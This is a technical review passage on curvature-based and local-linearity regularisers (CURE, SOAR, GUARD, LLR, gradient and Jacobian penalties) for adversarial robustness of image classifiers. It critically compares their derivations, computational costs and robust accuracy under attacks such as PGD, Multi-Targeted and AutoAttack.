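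The step h sets the distance over which CURE measures curvature. A tiny step would approximate the exact Hessian, which misses creases and nearly vanishes when the network is overconfident. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues raised h steadily from 0 to 1.5 over the first five passes, then held it there. It is unclear which pixel scale this value assumes. Since z has length 1, a step of 1.5 moves each of the 3,072 pixel values by 1.5/√3,072, or 0.027. The study gives pixel values on a scale from 0 to 255, where a change of 0.027 is negligible. But if the network received values between 0 and 1, as is common, the same step moves each value by 6.9 brightness levels, just within the attacker's budget of 8. That fits much better with the stated aim of measuring how the gradient changes over a neighbourhood rather than at a point.

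### What the penalty costs

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues count two backward passes for CURE, one for each gradient, and about ten for a strong attack during adversarial training. Two passes are enough to evaluate the penalty, but training on it also requires double backpropagation through both gradients.

The finite difference removes one order of differentiation, leaving only the mixed second derivative ∂²ℓ/∂θ∂x, at x and at x + hz. If computing it at each point takes as long as two to four gradients, in line with the ICLR Blogposts benchmark, an update takes as long as four to eight gradients. An update in adversarial training with ten PGD steps takes as long as 11 gradients. By this estimate, CURE is about 1.4 to 2.8 times as fast, while a count of backward passes suggests five times.

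CURE also saved time by fine-tuning a trained network for only 20 passes. This takes much less time than adversarial training from scratch, but the study's own adversarial fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 also took 20 passes.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

On CIFAR-10, against PGD-20 with a budget of 8/255, CURE raised the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 0.0% to 36.3%, while adversarial training reached 43.7%. On a WideResNet-28-10, CURE reached 41.4% and adversarial training 45.8%. Clean accuracy fell from about 95% to 81.2% on the ResNet and 83.1% on the WideResNet under CURE, compared with 79.4% and 87.3% under adversarial training. The adversarial training figures come from an earlier paper by Madry and colleagues, so the comparison does not control for the rest of the training procedure.

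The supplement by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also reports results for a ResNet-18 on SVHN, attacked with PGD-10 at the larger budget of 12/255. Accuracy under attack was 28.4% with CURE and 33% with adversarial training, though the 33% again comes from another paper. Clean accuracy was 91.1% with CURE and 93% with adversarial training.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also checked for gradient masking. Increasing the number of PGD steps to 40 or 100 lowered the WideResNet's accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%. They then tried SPSA, an attack that estimates slopes from the network's outputs at randomly chosen nearby points instead of using its gradients. The network's accuracy was 44.5% under SPSA, so the attack was weaker than PGD and gave no sign of masking. SPSA found a stronger perturbation than PGD for only a few of 1,000 images.

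These were good checks by the standards of 2018, and they rule out the crudest kinds of masking. But SPSA can also fail because it searches inefficiently.

### Re-tests with stronger attacks

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, tested CURE while developing LLR, a penalty on the error of the linear approximation. Their strongest attack, Multi-Targeted, tries to raise each wrong class's logit above the correct one in turn, and succeeds if any attempt works. Under this attack, a published CURE network kept 37.57% accuracy and an adversarially trained one kept 44.54%. The whole difference between 37.57% and the earlier 41.4% can't be attributed to a better attack, because the CURE network's clean accuracy of 80.76% doesn't exactly match that of either network in the 2018 paper. It kept 39.76% under their weakest attack, so the effect of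 the stronger attack is about two points.

Qin and colleagues also retrained CURE on a WideResNet-28-8 with softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, and reached 45.43%, an improvement of nearly eight points. They attribute their better baselines largely to a different learning-rate schedule, and they did not retrain CURE with ReLU, so the effects of softplus and the schedule cannot be separated. When they trained a larger network adversarially with each activation, softplus added 2.9 points.

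Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack and applied it to more than 50 published models. In all but one case they found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, often by more than 10%. CURE's drop was fairly small. RobustBench lists it at 38.50% under AutoAttack, 2.9 points below the original 41.4%. (The ranking labels the network a ResNet-18, but its clean accuracy of 83.11% matches the WideResNet in the 2018 paper.) RobustBench lists a network adversarially trained by Madry and colleagues at 44.04%.

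| Networks and attack | CURE | Adversarial training | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, PGD-20 | 36.3% | 43.7% | 7.4 |
| WideResNet-28-10, PGD-20 | 41.4% | 45.8% | 4.4 |
| Published networks, Multi-Targeted | 37.57% | 44.54% | 7.0 |
| WideResNet-28-8 with softplus, Multi-Targeted | 45.43% | 48.79% | 3.4 |
| WideResNet-40-8 with softplus, Multi-Targeted | 45.51% | 49.79% | 4.3 |
| Published networks, AutoAttack | 38.50% | 44.04% | 5.5 |

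Adversarial training beats CURE in every row, by three to seven points, so the abstract of the 2018 paper is too generous in describing CURE's robustness as "on par with adversarial training". The body of the paper acknowledges slightly worse results. Still, most of CURE's robustness is real. In the softplus experiment, the gap even narrowed under stronger attacks. On the WideResNet-28-8, adversarial training led by 8.2 points under the weakest attack and by 3.4 under the strongest.

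Reproducing the method may be harder than the table suggests. *SOAR* (Ma, Faghri and colleagues, 2020) reports that neither the public code for CURE nor a separate implementation matched the published results. Qin and colleagues evidently succeeded, but one of them, Alhussein Fawzi, also co-wrote the CURE paper.

### Does low curvature cause robustness?

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed CURE partly to test whether adversarial training makes networks robust by flattening the loss, or whether the flattening is only a side effect. If lowering the curvature without training on adversarial examples also made a network robust, then the flattening was probably the reason adversarial training works.

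During fine-tuning, accuracy under PGD-20 rose as the penalised quantity fell. The Frobenius norm of the whole Hessian, which they estimated from 100 random vectors, also fell, even though the penalty covered only one direction per picture. By the end, the curvature profile looked very similar to that of the adversarially fine-tuned network. They also point out that training on single-step FGSM examples had failed to give robustness in earlier work, so moving along the sign of the gradient is not enough by itself, and matching the gradients at the two points seems to matter.

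This is better evidence than a correlation, but the penalty does not isolate curvature. A network can reduce the difference between two gradients by making both of them smaller. Halving the gradients everywhere cuts the penalty to a quarter, and according to Theorem 1, smaller gradients increase robustness on their own. The paper does not report gradient norms before and after CURE, so some of the benefit may have come from smaller gradients. A better experiment would lower the curvature while holding the gradient norm and the loss gap fixed.

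Curvature also seems to be only part of the explanation. CURE nearly matched the curvature profile of adversarial training but fell short of the accuracy Madry and colleagues reported for that method. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that third-order and higher effects, or poorly chosen values of γ and h, might account for the gap. The results support the narrower claim that a network becomes substantially more robust when its gradient is made to change less across the attacker's range.

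### SOAR and the danger of measuring too close

SOAR, or second-order adversarial regularization, penalises the gradient and the Hessian together. Ma and colleagues derived it from the attacker's own problem, which is to maximise gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ within the budget. Under an ℓ∞ budget this is NP-hard, so they replaced the box of allowed perturbations with the ball that encloses it. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the ball has a radius of √3,072 × 8/255, or 1.74. They then joined the Hessian and the gradient in one slightly larger matrix,

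M = [ H  g ; gᵀ  1 ],

and penalised (dε² + 1)/2 · ‖Mz‖, where d is the number of pixel values and z is a random normal vector. A finite difference supplies the part of Mz that involves H, and one random vector per picture proved sufficient.

The bound is loose because the ball contains many perturbations that the attacker is not allowed to use. At the end of training, the worst loss that PGD found was 20.15 in the ball and 7.0 in the box. The proof also wrongly equates the average length of Mz with the Frobenius norm of M. In fact, the average squared length equals the squared norm. When one eigenvalue dominates, the average length is about 20% smaller than the norm, so the proof does not establish an upper bound on the attacker's gain.

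A more serious problem appeared in training. Ma and colleagues first measured the penalty at the training picture itself, and the network learned to be almost perfectly confident, with an average top probability of 99.99%. At such confidence the penalty all but vanishes, just as a penalty on the exact Hessian does. A random starting point nearby did no better. They then moved each picture by a single gradient step, using half the budget, before measuring. The three versions gave these results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

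| Where SOAR measures the penalty | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | PGD-20 transferred from another network |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the picture | 91.73% | 89.24% | 2.86% |
| At a random nearby point | 91.70% | 90.82% | 9.16% |
| After one gradient step | 87.95% | 56.06% | 79.25% |

The 89.24% in the top row overstates the network's robustness, because perturbations crafted on an ordinary network reduced its accuracy to 2.86%. This failure also bears on the causal question about CURE, since it shows that a network can have almost no curvature at its training images and still be defenceless.

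Measuring after a gradient step seemed to fix the problem. Accuracy under PGD-20 was 56.06%, 13 points higher than with adversarial training on the same small network, a ResNet-10. It fell only slightly when Ma and colleagues used 1,000 steps (54.69%) or 50 restarts (54.20%). They then ran the four attacks in AutoAttack separately. In the table below, FOAR is their first-order version, which penalises only the gradient.

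| Attack at 8/255 | Adversarial training | FOAR | SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-20 | 42.86% | 32.28% | 56.06% |
| Automatic PGD on the cross-entropy | 41.57% | 31.15% | 53.40% |
| Square | 47.84% | 35.92% | 35.94% |
| FAB, targeted | 39.68% | 27.92% | 20.22% |
| Automatic PGD on the logit ratio, targeted | 38.99% | 27.56% | 18.25% |

SOAR's accuracy under the full AutoAttack is at most 18.25%, since an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Adversarial training lost about four percentage points between the top and bottom rows, while SOAR lost almost 38. SOAR was also less accurate than FOAR under the strongest attack, so the second-order term reduced accuracy there.

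Ma and colleagues offer three possible explanations. SOAR may have overfitted to attacks on the cross-entropy, it may still mask gradients to some extent, or its Taylor approximation may hold only for smaller budgets. SOAR's 52.64% accuracy under the targeted logit attack at 4/255 supports the last explanation, though adversarial training reached 60.11%. The evidence for masking seems stronger. Accuracy was more than 17 points lower under Square than under the cross-entropy attack, which exceeds *Auto-ART*'s threshold for a suspicious discrepancy. The network also remained very confident, with an average top probability of 97.71%, compared with 70.33% after adversarial training.

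They also argue that SOAR is not a failed defence, because masking alone would have left 0% accuracy against attacks that use no gradients. But surviving Square, one such attack, does not establish robustness. In their tests at an ℓ2 budget of 1.74, SOAR kept 21.34% accuracy under Square but 0.97% under the targeted logit attack, against which adversarial training kept 22.00%.

The finite-difference step is one plausible reason that CURE withstood stronger attacks and SOAR did not. SOAR used a step of 0.01 in a random direction, with pixel values between 0 and 1, which shifts a typical value by about a twentieth of a brightness level. CURE's step, if it was on the same scale, was 150 times as long and was taken in a direction where the loss was likely to curve. SOAR would then have measured something close to the exact Hessian, which overconfidence can suppress, while CURE would have measured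 changes across most of the attacker's range. This is a conjecture, because the two methods differ in several other ways and nobody in these studies varied the step alone.

SOAR was also slow. Ma and colleagues count three forward and four backward passes per batch, compared with 11 of each for adversarial training with ten PGD steps. Yet one pass through the data with a WideResNet took 26.5 minutes with SOAR and 19 minutes with adversarial training. They believe a faster implementation is possible, but the result suggests that the number of passes is a poor guide to training time for any penalty that needs double backpropagation, including CURE. SOAR also failed to improve networks with batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales activations, so they removed batch normalisation from the ResNet-10. Deeper networks were hard to train without it, and they did not report SOAR's robustness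 on a WideResNet.

### GUARD and robust distilled datasets

Xue, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Dataset Distillation by Curvature Regularization*, applied CURE's penalty to dataset distillation, which replaces a large training set with a few synthetic pictures per class to make training faster. Their method, GUARD, builds on the distillation procedure SRe²L, which trains a network on the real data and then synthesises pictures from it. GUARD adds the curvature penalty when training that first network, with the plain gradient as the direction. Anyone who later trains on the synthetic pictures uses ordinary training, so any robustness the new network has must come from the pictures.

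The tests used a perturbation budget of 1/255, far below the usual 8/255 or 4/255. On Imagenette, a ResNet-18 trained on the distilled images had the following accuracy under AutoAttack. The third column gives the accuracy with the best gradient penalty that Xue and colleagues tried in place of the curvature penalty.

| Synthetic pictures per class | No penalty | Best gradient penalty | GUARD |
|---|---|---|---|
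| 1 | 12.12% | 13.25% | 15.81% |
| 10 | 4.99% | 16.87% | 19.69% |
| 50 | 12.91% | 35.59% | 42.47% |

GUARD did best in each case, but with 10 or 50 images per class the gradient penalty achieved about three-quarters or more of GUARD's improvement. On full ImageNet, with 50 images per class, GUARD raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 0.47% to 7.03% and lowered clean accuracy from 46.80% to 39.89%.

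The theory behind GUARD is weaker than its results. For a perturbation of size ρ, Xue and colleagues bound the loss under attack by the sum of the ordinary loss, ρ times the gradient norm, ½ρ² times the largest eigenvalue, and a term for how well the synthetic pictures represent the real ones. They assume that the loss is convex in the picture, which a neural network's loss generally is not, and then drop the gradient term, arguing that gradients are small near a minimum. But ρ² shrinks faster than ρ, so the gradient should matter most relative to the curvature when the perturbation is small.

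The comparison with other methods also needs care. Xue and colleagues report that GUARD beat adversarial training inside the distillation procedure, but that baseline scored between 9.93% and 12.81% on every test, with or without an attack. Guessing among ten classes gives 10%, so the baseline had hardly learned anything. MTT, a distillation method that used a different network and no robustness penalty, did better than GUARD at 10 pictures per class, scoring 33.72% under AutoAttack. Some published figures cannot be right. One CIFAR-10 experiment lists a network at 30.95% clean accuracy and 46.88% under PGD, although an attack can only remove correct answers.

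Xue and colleagues report that an iteration takes 0.007 seconds with GUARD and 2.198 seconds with adversarial training, more than 300 times as long. They attribute the difference to GUARD needing only one extra forward pass, but this explanation omits the second gradient and the double backpropagation. Even if the penalty took no time, adversarial training with ten PGD steps would take only about 11 times as long as GUARD, so most of the reported gap must come from something other than the curvature penalty. Peak memory differed much less, at 3,851 MiB for GUARD and 4,211 MiB for adversarial training.

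## Penalising the error of the linear approximation

CURE measures how much the gradient changes over one step in one chosen direction. The local linearity regulariser (LLR), which Qin and colleagues introduced in 2019, searches the allowed perturbations for the one where the loss differs most from its linear approximation, and penalises the size of that difference. They designed it to make robust training faster, because a nearly linear loss needs only a short search for the worst perturbation.

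The idea came from an experiment in which Qin and colleagues adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, varying only the number of PGD steps. They then measured the largest error of the linear approximation within that budget and attacked the networks with Multi-Targeted, their strongest attack.

| PGD steps during training | Largest linear error | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
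|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | around 10 | 84.42% | 0.0% |
| 2 | around 10 | 83.67% | 0.0% |
| 4 | around 0.1 | 87.70% | 45.91% |
| 8 | around 0.1 | 87.20% | 46.03% |
| 16 | around 0.1 | 86.78% | 46.14% |

Guessing among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3, so an error of 10 is easily large enough for the prediction to be wrong. In the top two rows, the loss had become so jagged that one- or two-step attacks no longer found the adversarial examples, a problem called gradient masking. Qin and colleagues reasoned that penalising the linear error directly would prevent this.

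### The measure and its bound

For a perturbation δ, the error of the first-order Taylor approximation is

g(δ; x) = |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δᵀ∇ℓ(x)|,

and the local linearity measure is its largest value within the budget:

γ(ε, x) = max over allowed δ of g(δ; x).

On a quadratic loss, g equals ½|δᵀHδ|, so γ measures curvature without requiring the Hessian to be computed. The curved loss from the first section, 0.2 + r + 5r², has an error of 5r², or 0.2 at r = 0.2. γ also captures creases, since the earlier function that is flat up to 0.1 and then climbs with slope 10 has a linear error of 1 at 0.2. Because γ is the maximum over every perturbation up to ε, it doesn't require a finite-difference step, the choice of which may have determined how CURE and SOAR fared.

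The measure leads to a bound on what an attacker can achieve. For every allowed δ,

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δᵀ∇ℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x).

The proof adds and subtracts δᵀ∇ℓ(x) inside the absolute value on the left, so that the change in loss becomes the linear prediction plus its error. By the triangle inequality, the absolute change in loss is at most |δᵀ∇ℓ(x)| + g(δ; x), and g is never larger than γ.

The theorem behind CURE assumes a quadratic loss, whereas this bound only requires the loss to be differentiable at x. The bound still does not certify a trained network, because a search with a few gradient steps finds a large error that may be well below the true maximum.

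### Why a small error also limits the slope

For a general loss, a small γ does not limit the first term of the bound, because a steep straight line has a linear error of zero. Cross-entropy is different because of its shape. With two classes it equals log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the logit of the correct class minus that of the other. This curve is nearly level when the network is confidently right, has a slope close to −1 when it is confidently wrong, and bends in between. If the logits change roughly linearly with the image, the loss can stay straight across the whole budget only where it is almost level or where the network is confidently wrong.

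The general argument uses the Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian, G = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J. Let Δz = Jδ be the predicted change in the logits, and let A be its average weighted by the class probabilities p. Then

δᵀGδ = Σₖ pₖ(Δzₖ − A)² and δᵀ∇ℓ(x) = A − Δz_y.

The first expression is a variance, and the correct class y alone contributes p_y(Δz_y − A)² to it, which is p_y times the square of the second expression. The squared slope term is therefore at most δᵀGδ/p_y. If e is whatever the Gauss–Newton approximation misses, ½δᵀGδ is at most γ + |e|, and so

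|δᵀ∇ℓ(x)| ≤ √[(2/p_y)(γ(ε, x) + |e|)].

Qin and colleagues derive the same inequality using Cauchy–Schwarz. With p_y = 0.9, a negligible e and γ = 0.1, the slope term can be at most 0.47. Cutting γ to 0.01 lowers this limit only to 0.15, because the limit scales with the square root of γ. The guarantee is weaker still when the network gives the correct class a low probability, or when the logits themselves curve strongly and e is large. The inequality therefore shows why penalising γ alone might work, but the slope term can still be large enough for a separate gradient penalty to reduce it considerably.

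### The algorithm and what it costs

Each update of the weights has three stages:

1. Draw a random starting perturbation δ within the budget.
2. Take M gradient steps that increase g(δ; x), moving δ back inside the budget after each one.
3. Update the weights to reduce a weighted sum of the ordinary loss ℓ(x), the error g(δ; x) and the slope term |δᵀ∇ℓ(x)|.

In the second stage, the gradient of g with respect to δ is, up to sign, ∇ℓ(x + δ) − ∇ℓ(x). CURE penalises the length of this same difference. On a quadratic loss the difference equals Hδ, so repeated steps turn δ towards directions of high curvature, much as the power method does. The difference is zero at δ = 0, so the search has to start elsewhere.

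Qin and colleagues took these steps with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each coordinate's gradient, and a step size of 0.1. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, this step would be 25.5 brightness levels, more than the full width of the CIFAR-10 budget. A single step would then move most pixel values to the edge of the allowed range, which may help explain why so few steps could be enough. They also replaced ReLU with softplus to make the loss smooth, and raised the budget gradually from zero at the start of training.

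The method avoids third derivatives, but both penalties contain δᵀ∇ℓ(x), so updating the weights still requires double backpropagation. If that counts as two to four gradients, one update takes roughly M + 4 to M + 6 gradients. With M = 2, this is six to eight, compared with 31 for adversarial training with 30 PGD steps. A later penalty called ELLE avoids the inner gradient by checking linearity with three forward passes (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026, *SORA*).

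The method saves computation only if the inner search is short. For their best CIFAR-10 results, Qin and colleagues used 10 inner steps on one network and 15 on another. By the same count, those runs needed 14 to 21 gradients per update, while adversarial training with ten steps needs 11.

### Two inner steps on CIFAR-10

To test whether LLR prevents masking, Qin and colleagues trained WideResNet-28-8 networks with very short searches. They switched off LLR's slope term so that it penalised only the error of the linear approximation.

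| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under Multi-Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, 1 step | 88.45% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training, 2 steps | 76.63% | 0.00% |
| LLR, 1 step | 93.03% | 1.60% |
| LLR, 2 steps | 90.46% | 44.50% |

LLR with two steps reduced the linear error to about the level that adversarial training reached with 20 steps. It failed almost completely with one step, so LLR's search can also miss a network's linear error if the search is short enough.

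The 0% for two-step adversarial training seems to come from a poor baseline. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) trained a smaller ResNet-18 with two PGD steps and got 48.43% accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts, averaged over five runs. They attribute the difference to their learning-rate schedule, a well-chosen step size, and the use of ordinary sign steps instead of Adam. Multi-Targeted is a somewhat stronger attack, but they expect it to lower accuracy by only about a point. Two-step training can still collapse at larger perturbation budgets. At 16/255, theirs averaged 9.92%, with a standard deviation of 14 points between runs.

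Qin and colleagues' own results also weaken the case for two-step LLR on CIFAR-10. Four-step adversarial training takes about five gradients per update and reached 45.91% accuracy under attack, slightly more than LLR, which takes six to eight. The adversarially trained network was a little wider, which helps, and LLR's clean accuracy was almost three points higher. But a few more attack steps seem to have solved the masking problem with about as little computation.

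LLR did better on a WideResNet-40-8 with the longer search and the slope term restored. Every network used softplus. The untargeted attack raises the logit of whichever wrong class currently has the highest one.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Untargeted | Multi-Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.27% | 55.26% | 49.79% |
| TRADES | 88.11% | 51.65% | 50.53% |
| LLR | 86.28% | 54.95% | 52.81% |

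Adversarial training was marginally more accurate than LLR under the weaker attack, but its accuracy fell by 5.5 points under the stronger one, while LLR's fell by 2.1. This would be expected if LLR made the loss easier for an attack to maximise, since a weak attack would then already come close to the worst case. LLR's three-point lead over adversarial training is clear, but its lead over TRADES depends on which TRADES network is used. The published one, a WideResNet-34-10, had 52.58% accuracy under the same attack, only 0.2 points less than LLR.

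### ImageNet, and where the gain came from

The most striking results are for a ResNet-152 on ImageNet. The denoising network in the table has extra blocks that filter its internal activations and is also trained adversarially.

| Budget | Method | Inner steps | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | Adversarial training | 30 | 69.20% | 39.70% |
| 4/255 | Denoising network | 30 | 69.70% | 38.90% |
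| 4/255 | LLR | 2 | 72.70% | 47.00% |
| 16/255 | Adversarial training | 30 | 64.10% | 6.30% |
| 16/255 | Denoising network | 30 | 66.80% | 7.50% |
| 16/255 | LLR | 10 | 51.20% | 6.10% |

At a perturbation size of 4/255, LLR took 7 hours on 128 TPUv3 cores and adversarial training took 36. LLR was therefore about five times faster, roughly as expected from the number of gradients each method computes. Qin and colleagues tested on only the first 1,000 images, which gives each robust accuracy a sampling error of about 1.6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain LLR's 7.3-point lead. They ran the untargeted attack with 200 steps and 20 restarts, but left out the Multi-Targeted attack because looping over a thousand classes could have taken days even on 50 graphics cards.

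In an ablation on ImageNet, LLR reached 41.30% when it penalised only the linear error and 47.00% when the gradient penalty was added. Penalising the linear error alone put LLR just 1.6 points ahead of adversarial training, which is within the sampling error, and the gradient penalty added the other 5.7. The inequality that makes γ sufficient in theory was evidently too loose on ImageNet. The gradient penalty mattered less on CIFAR-10, where it raised the accuracy of a WideResNet-28-8 under Multi-Targeted from 49.38% to 51.13%.

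The activation function may also account for part of the lead. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-152 on ImageNet with a single attack step. Its accuracy under PGD-200 was 39.4% with ReLU and 46.0% with SiLU, a smooth alternative. These figures are close to the 39.70% and 47.00% above. Qin and colleagues report using softplus on ImageNet but do not state explicitly whether their adversarially trained baseline also used it. If that baseline used ReLU, most of LLR's lead could have come from the smooth activation. The match is suggestive at best, because the two studies used different attacks and different test images.

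Xie and colleagues' ReLU result also suggests that the 36-hour baseline was needlessly slow. Their single-step training reached about the same robust accuracy on the same architecture, and they say it takes only about 1.5 times as long as ordinary training. LLR was five times as fast as a 30-step method, but it was probably slower than a single-step method that would have worked as well.

At 16/255, LLR was no more robust than adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was 13 points lower. Qin and colleagues argue that this budget is too large to be meaningful because the attack visibly changes the picture. In one example it erased the kerb beside a bobsled track. The large budget may explain the low robust accuracy of all three methods, but not LLR's loss of clean accuracy. Forcing the loss to stay nearly linear over a range four times as wide is a much stronger constraint, and the network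 may have lost useful features in meeting it. The training details are also puzzling, because Qin and colleagues describe raising the budget over 90 passes through the data but stopping after 55, in which case training never reached 16/255.

### AutoAttack and the years since

LLR's CIFAR-10 result held up better when re-tested than almost any other from its time. Croce and Hein measured 52.84% accuracy for the WideResNet-40-8 under AutoAttack, against the 52.81% that Qin and colleagues had reported, making LLR the one exception to the drops they found elsewhere. The original evaluation was unusually thorough, with 200 steps and the equivalent of 180 restarts. The separate attacks also show no sign of masking, since Square left 60.01% accuracy and the targeted attack on the logit ratio left 52.85%. Croce and Hein did not test the ImageNet network.

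LLR's lead was short-lived. In 2020, an adversarially trained WideResNet-34-20 reached 53.42% under AutoAttack because its training stopped before it overfitted. On ImageNet, Xie and colleagues reached 58.6% at 4/255 in the same year with a much larger network. In a copy of the RobustBench ranking from April 2026, LLR ranks 69th of 99 entries on CIFAR-10. Many of the entries above it use larger networks or extra data, but a WideResNet-34-10 from 2024 reached 57.09% without extra data, a little over four points more than LLR.

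Researchers have also penalised the linear error to remedy the collapse of single-step adversarial training. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (Li and Yu, 2022) added this penalty to single-step training and reached 45.8% accuracy under AutoAttack. However, *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (Sivashankar, 2021) found that a simple network could avoid the collapse without high local linearity.

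### How far networks are actually linear

LLR trains the loss to be linear over the attacker's whole budget, which extends far beyond the range where trained networks are naturally linear. Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (November 2026) measured that range in *How Local Is Local Enough?* for image encoders, the part of a network that turns a picture into a list of features. They perturbed each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures in random directions and compared the change in the features with the first-order prediction. The departure scale is the smallest perturbation at which the squared length of the change differs from the prediction by more than about 10%, or its direction differs by more than a similar tolerance. They report it in brightness levels, as the root-mean-square change per pixel value.

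The median departure scale, the distance over which the linear prediction holds, was between 0.05 and 0.31 levels in a random direction across the seven main encoders. This is typically less than the rounding error of an ordinary 8-bit picture. The median was smaller still in the direction to which the encoder was most sensitive, and in four of the seven it was at or below 0.0066 levels, the smallest change tested. For a supervised ResNet-50, whose median in a random direction was 0.15 levels, a budget of 4/255 is about 27 times that distance.

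These measurements support penalising the error across the full budget. They also fit the earlier conjecture that SOAR measured curvature too close to the picture, since its finite-difference step is shorter than the departure scale of a typical supervised encoder. The error also depends on direction. On CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found much larger linear errors at 8/255 along FGSM perturbations than along random ones, and the errors grew as the perturbation changed more of the pixel values. Searching for the worst direction should therefore find much larger errors than sampling directions at random.

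Adversarial training lengthens the linear range, but not nearly enough to cover the budget. Szymkowiak and colleagues compared ordinary encoders with others trained at 4/255:

| Encoder | Ordinary training | Adversarial training at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.23 levels | 0.38 levels |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.13 levels | 0.42 levels |
| ViT-S | 0.23 levels | 0.77 levels |

With a budget of 8/255, the ResNet-50's departure scale fell to 0.09, below the ordinary network's. So a network can be robust even though its features stop following the linear prediction at a small fraction of the budget.

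This is consistent with the small values of γ that Qin and colleagues measured after adversarial training, because Szymkowiak and colleagues judge the error relative to the predicted change in the features, while γ is an absolute error in the loss. If the linear approximation predicts that the loss will rise by 0.02 and it rises by 0.06, the prediction is wrong by a factor of three, but the absolute error is only 0.04, too little to matter to most attackers. In a series of ResNet-50s trained with Euclidean budgets, the departure scale hardly changed as the budget grew, while the mean squared length of the predicted change in the features shrank about 1,700-fold.

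If a loss changes very little, its γ is small whether or not it is linear. Adversarially trained networks may therefore have a low γ more because their loss changes little than because it is close to linear. This would also fit the large contribution of LLR's slope term on ImageNet. Measuring the departure scale of a network trained with LLR would help settle the question, but Szymkowiak and colleagues did not include such a network.

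## Penalising the input gradient instead of the curvature

On ImageNet, most of LLR's lead over adversarial training came from its slope term rather than its penalty on the linear error. A simpler method drops the linear error and penalises only the slope:

ℓ(x) + λ·‖∇ℓ(x)‖.

This gradient-norm penalty needs neither a Hessian nor a search for the worst perturbation. But a small gradient gives little protection where the loss curves sharply, as the theorem behind CURE shows. The penalty can match adversarial training only if the loss also becomes more linear during training, and the formula has no term that encourages this.

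### Matching the norm to the attacker

Suppose the loss is exactly linear within the budget. The attacker then picks the perturbation δ that maximises gᵀδ, and the gain depends on how the budget measures size. With a gradient of (3, −4) and a budget of 0.1, the best moves are:

| Attacker's limit | Best perturbation | Rise in loss | Matching norm of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each value changes by at most 0.1 (ℓ∞) | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.7 | Sum of absolute slopes (ℓ1) |
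| Euclidean length is at most 0.1 (ℓ2) | (0.06, −0.08) | 0.5 | Euclidean length (ℓ2) |
| Absolute changes add up to at most 0.1 (ℓ1) | (0, −0.1) | 0.4 | Largest absolute slope (ℓ∞) |

In each row, the rise is 0.1 times the norm in the last column, which mathematicians call the dual of the attacker's norm and write as ‖g‖∗. For any linear loss,

max over allowed δ of ℓ(x + δ) = ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖∗.

Adversarial training minimises the left-hand side, and training with a gradient penalty of weight ε minimises the right-hand side. The two methods are identical when the loss is linear. On a curved loss, the two sides differ by at most γ(ε, x), the error of the linear approximation, which LLR penalises.

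That error is unlikely to be small in an ordinary network. Szymkowiak and colleagues also measured how far the linear prediction holds when it may be off by 50% instead of 10%. The median distance was still below one brightness level in six of the seven main encoders, while attackers are usually allowed changes of four or eight levels.

Penalising the gradient in the wrong norm can leave a network highly vulnerable to attack. A gradient with an ℓ2 norm of 1 has an ℓ1 norm of 1 if it is concentrated on a single pixel value, but about 55 if it is spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. An ℓ2 penalty is the same for both gradients, although an ℓ∞ attacker gains about 55 times as much from the second.

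Many versions of the penalty square the norm. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, derive the square by replacing the strict budget with a cost. The attacker may make a change of any size t but pays t²/(2s), where s sets how cheap large changes are. If the curvature never exceeds C, the attacker's net gain is at most

‖g‖∗t + ½Ct² − t²/(2s).

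If sC < 1, this is largest at t = s‖g‖∗/(1 − sC), where it equals ½λ‖g‖∗² with λ = s/(1 − sC). Curvature therefore enters only through the coefficient λ, which Finlay and Oberman treat as a constant to tune. But C depends on the network's weights, so fixing λ removes the penalty on C.

### From double backpropagation to Jacobian penalties

Drucker and Le Cun penalised the squared length of the input gradient in the early 1990s to improve accuracy on unseen data. Gu and Rigazio proposed a related penalty against adversarial examples in 2014, but penalised each layer separately because they thought the full version required too much computation. Ross and Doshi-Velez used the squared ℓ2 gradient norm as a defence in 2017, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tried the unsquared dual norm on CIFAR-10 in 2018. According to Finlay and Oberman, the evidence for gradient penalties was still mixed in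 2019, and none had matched multi-step adversarial training.

A close relative penalises the Jacobian J, the table of slopes of every logit with respect to every pixel value. The chain rule connects it to the gradient of the loss:

∇ℓ(x) = Jᵀ(p − y),

where p and y are the predicted probabilities and the correct label, as in the Gauss–Newton split. When the network is confidently right, p − y is almost zero, so the loss can have a tiny gradient while the logits remain steep. Wu and Li (2024), in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, give this as the main difference between the two penalties. With two classes and p = 0.99, the loss gradient is only 1% of the slope of the logit gap. A Jacobian penalty therefore blocks the escape through overconfidence that spoiled SOAR.

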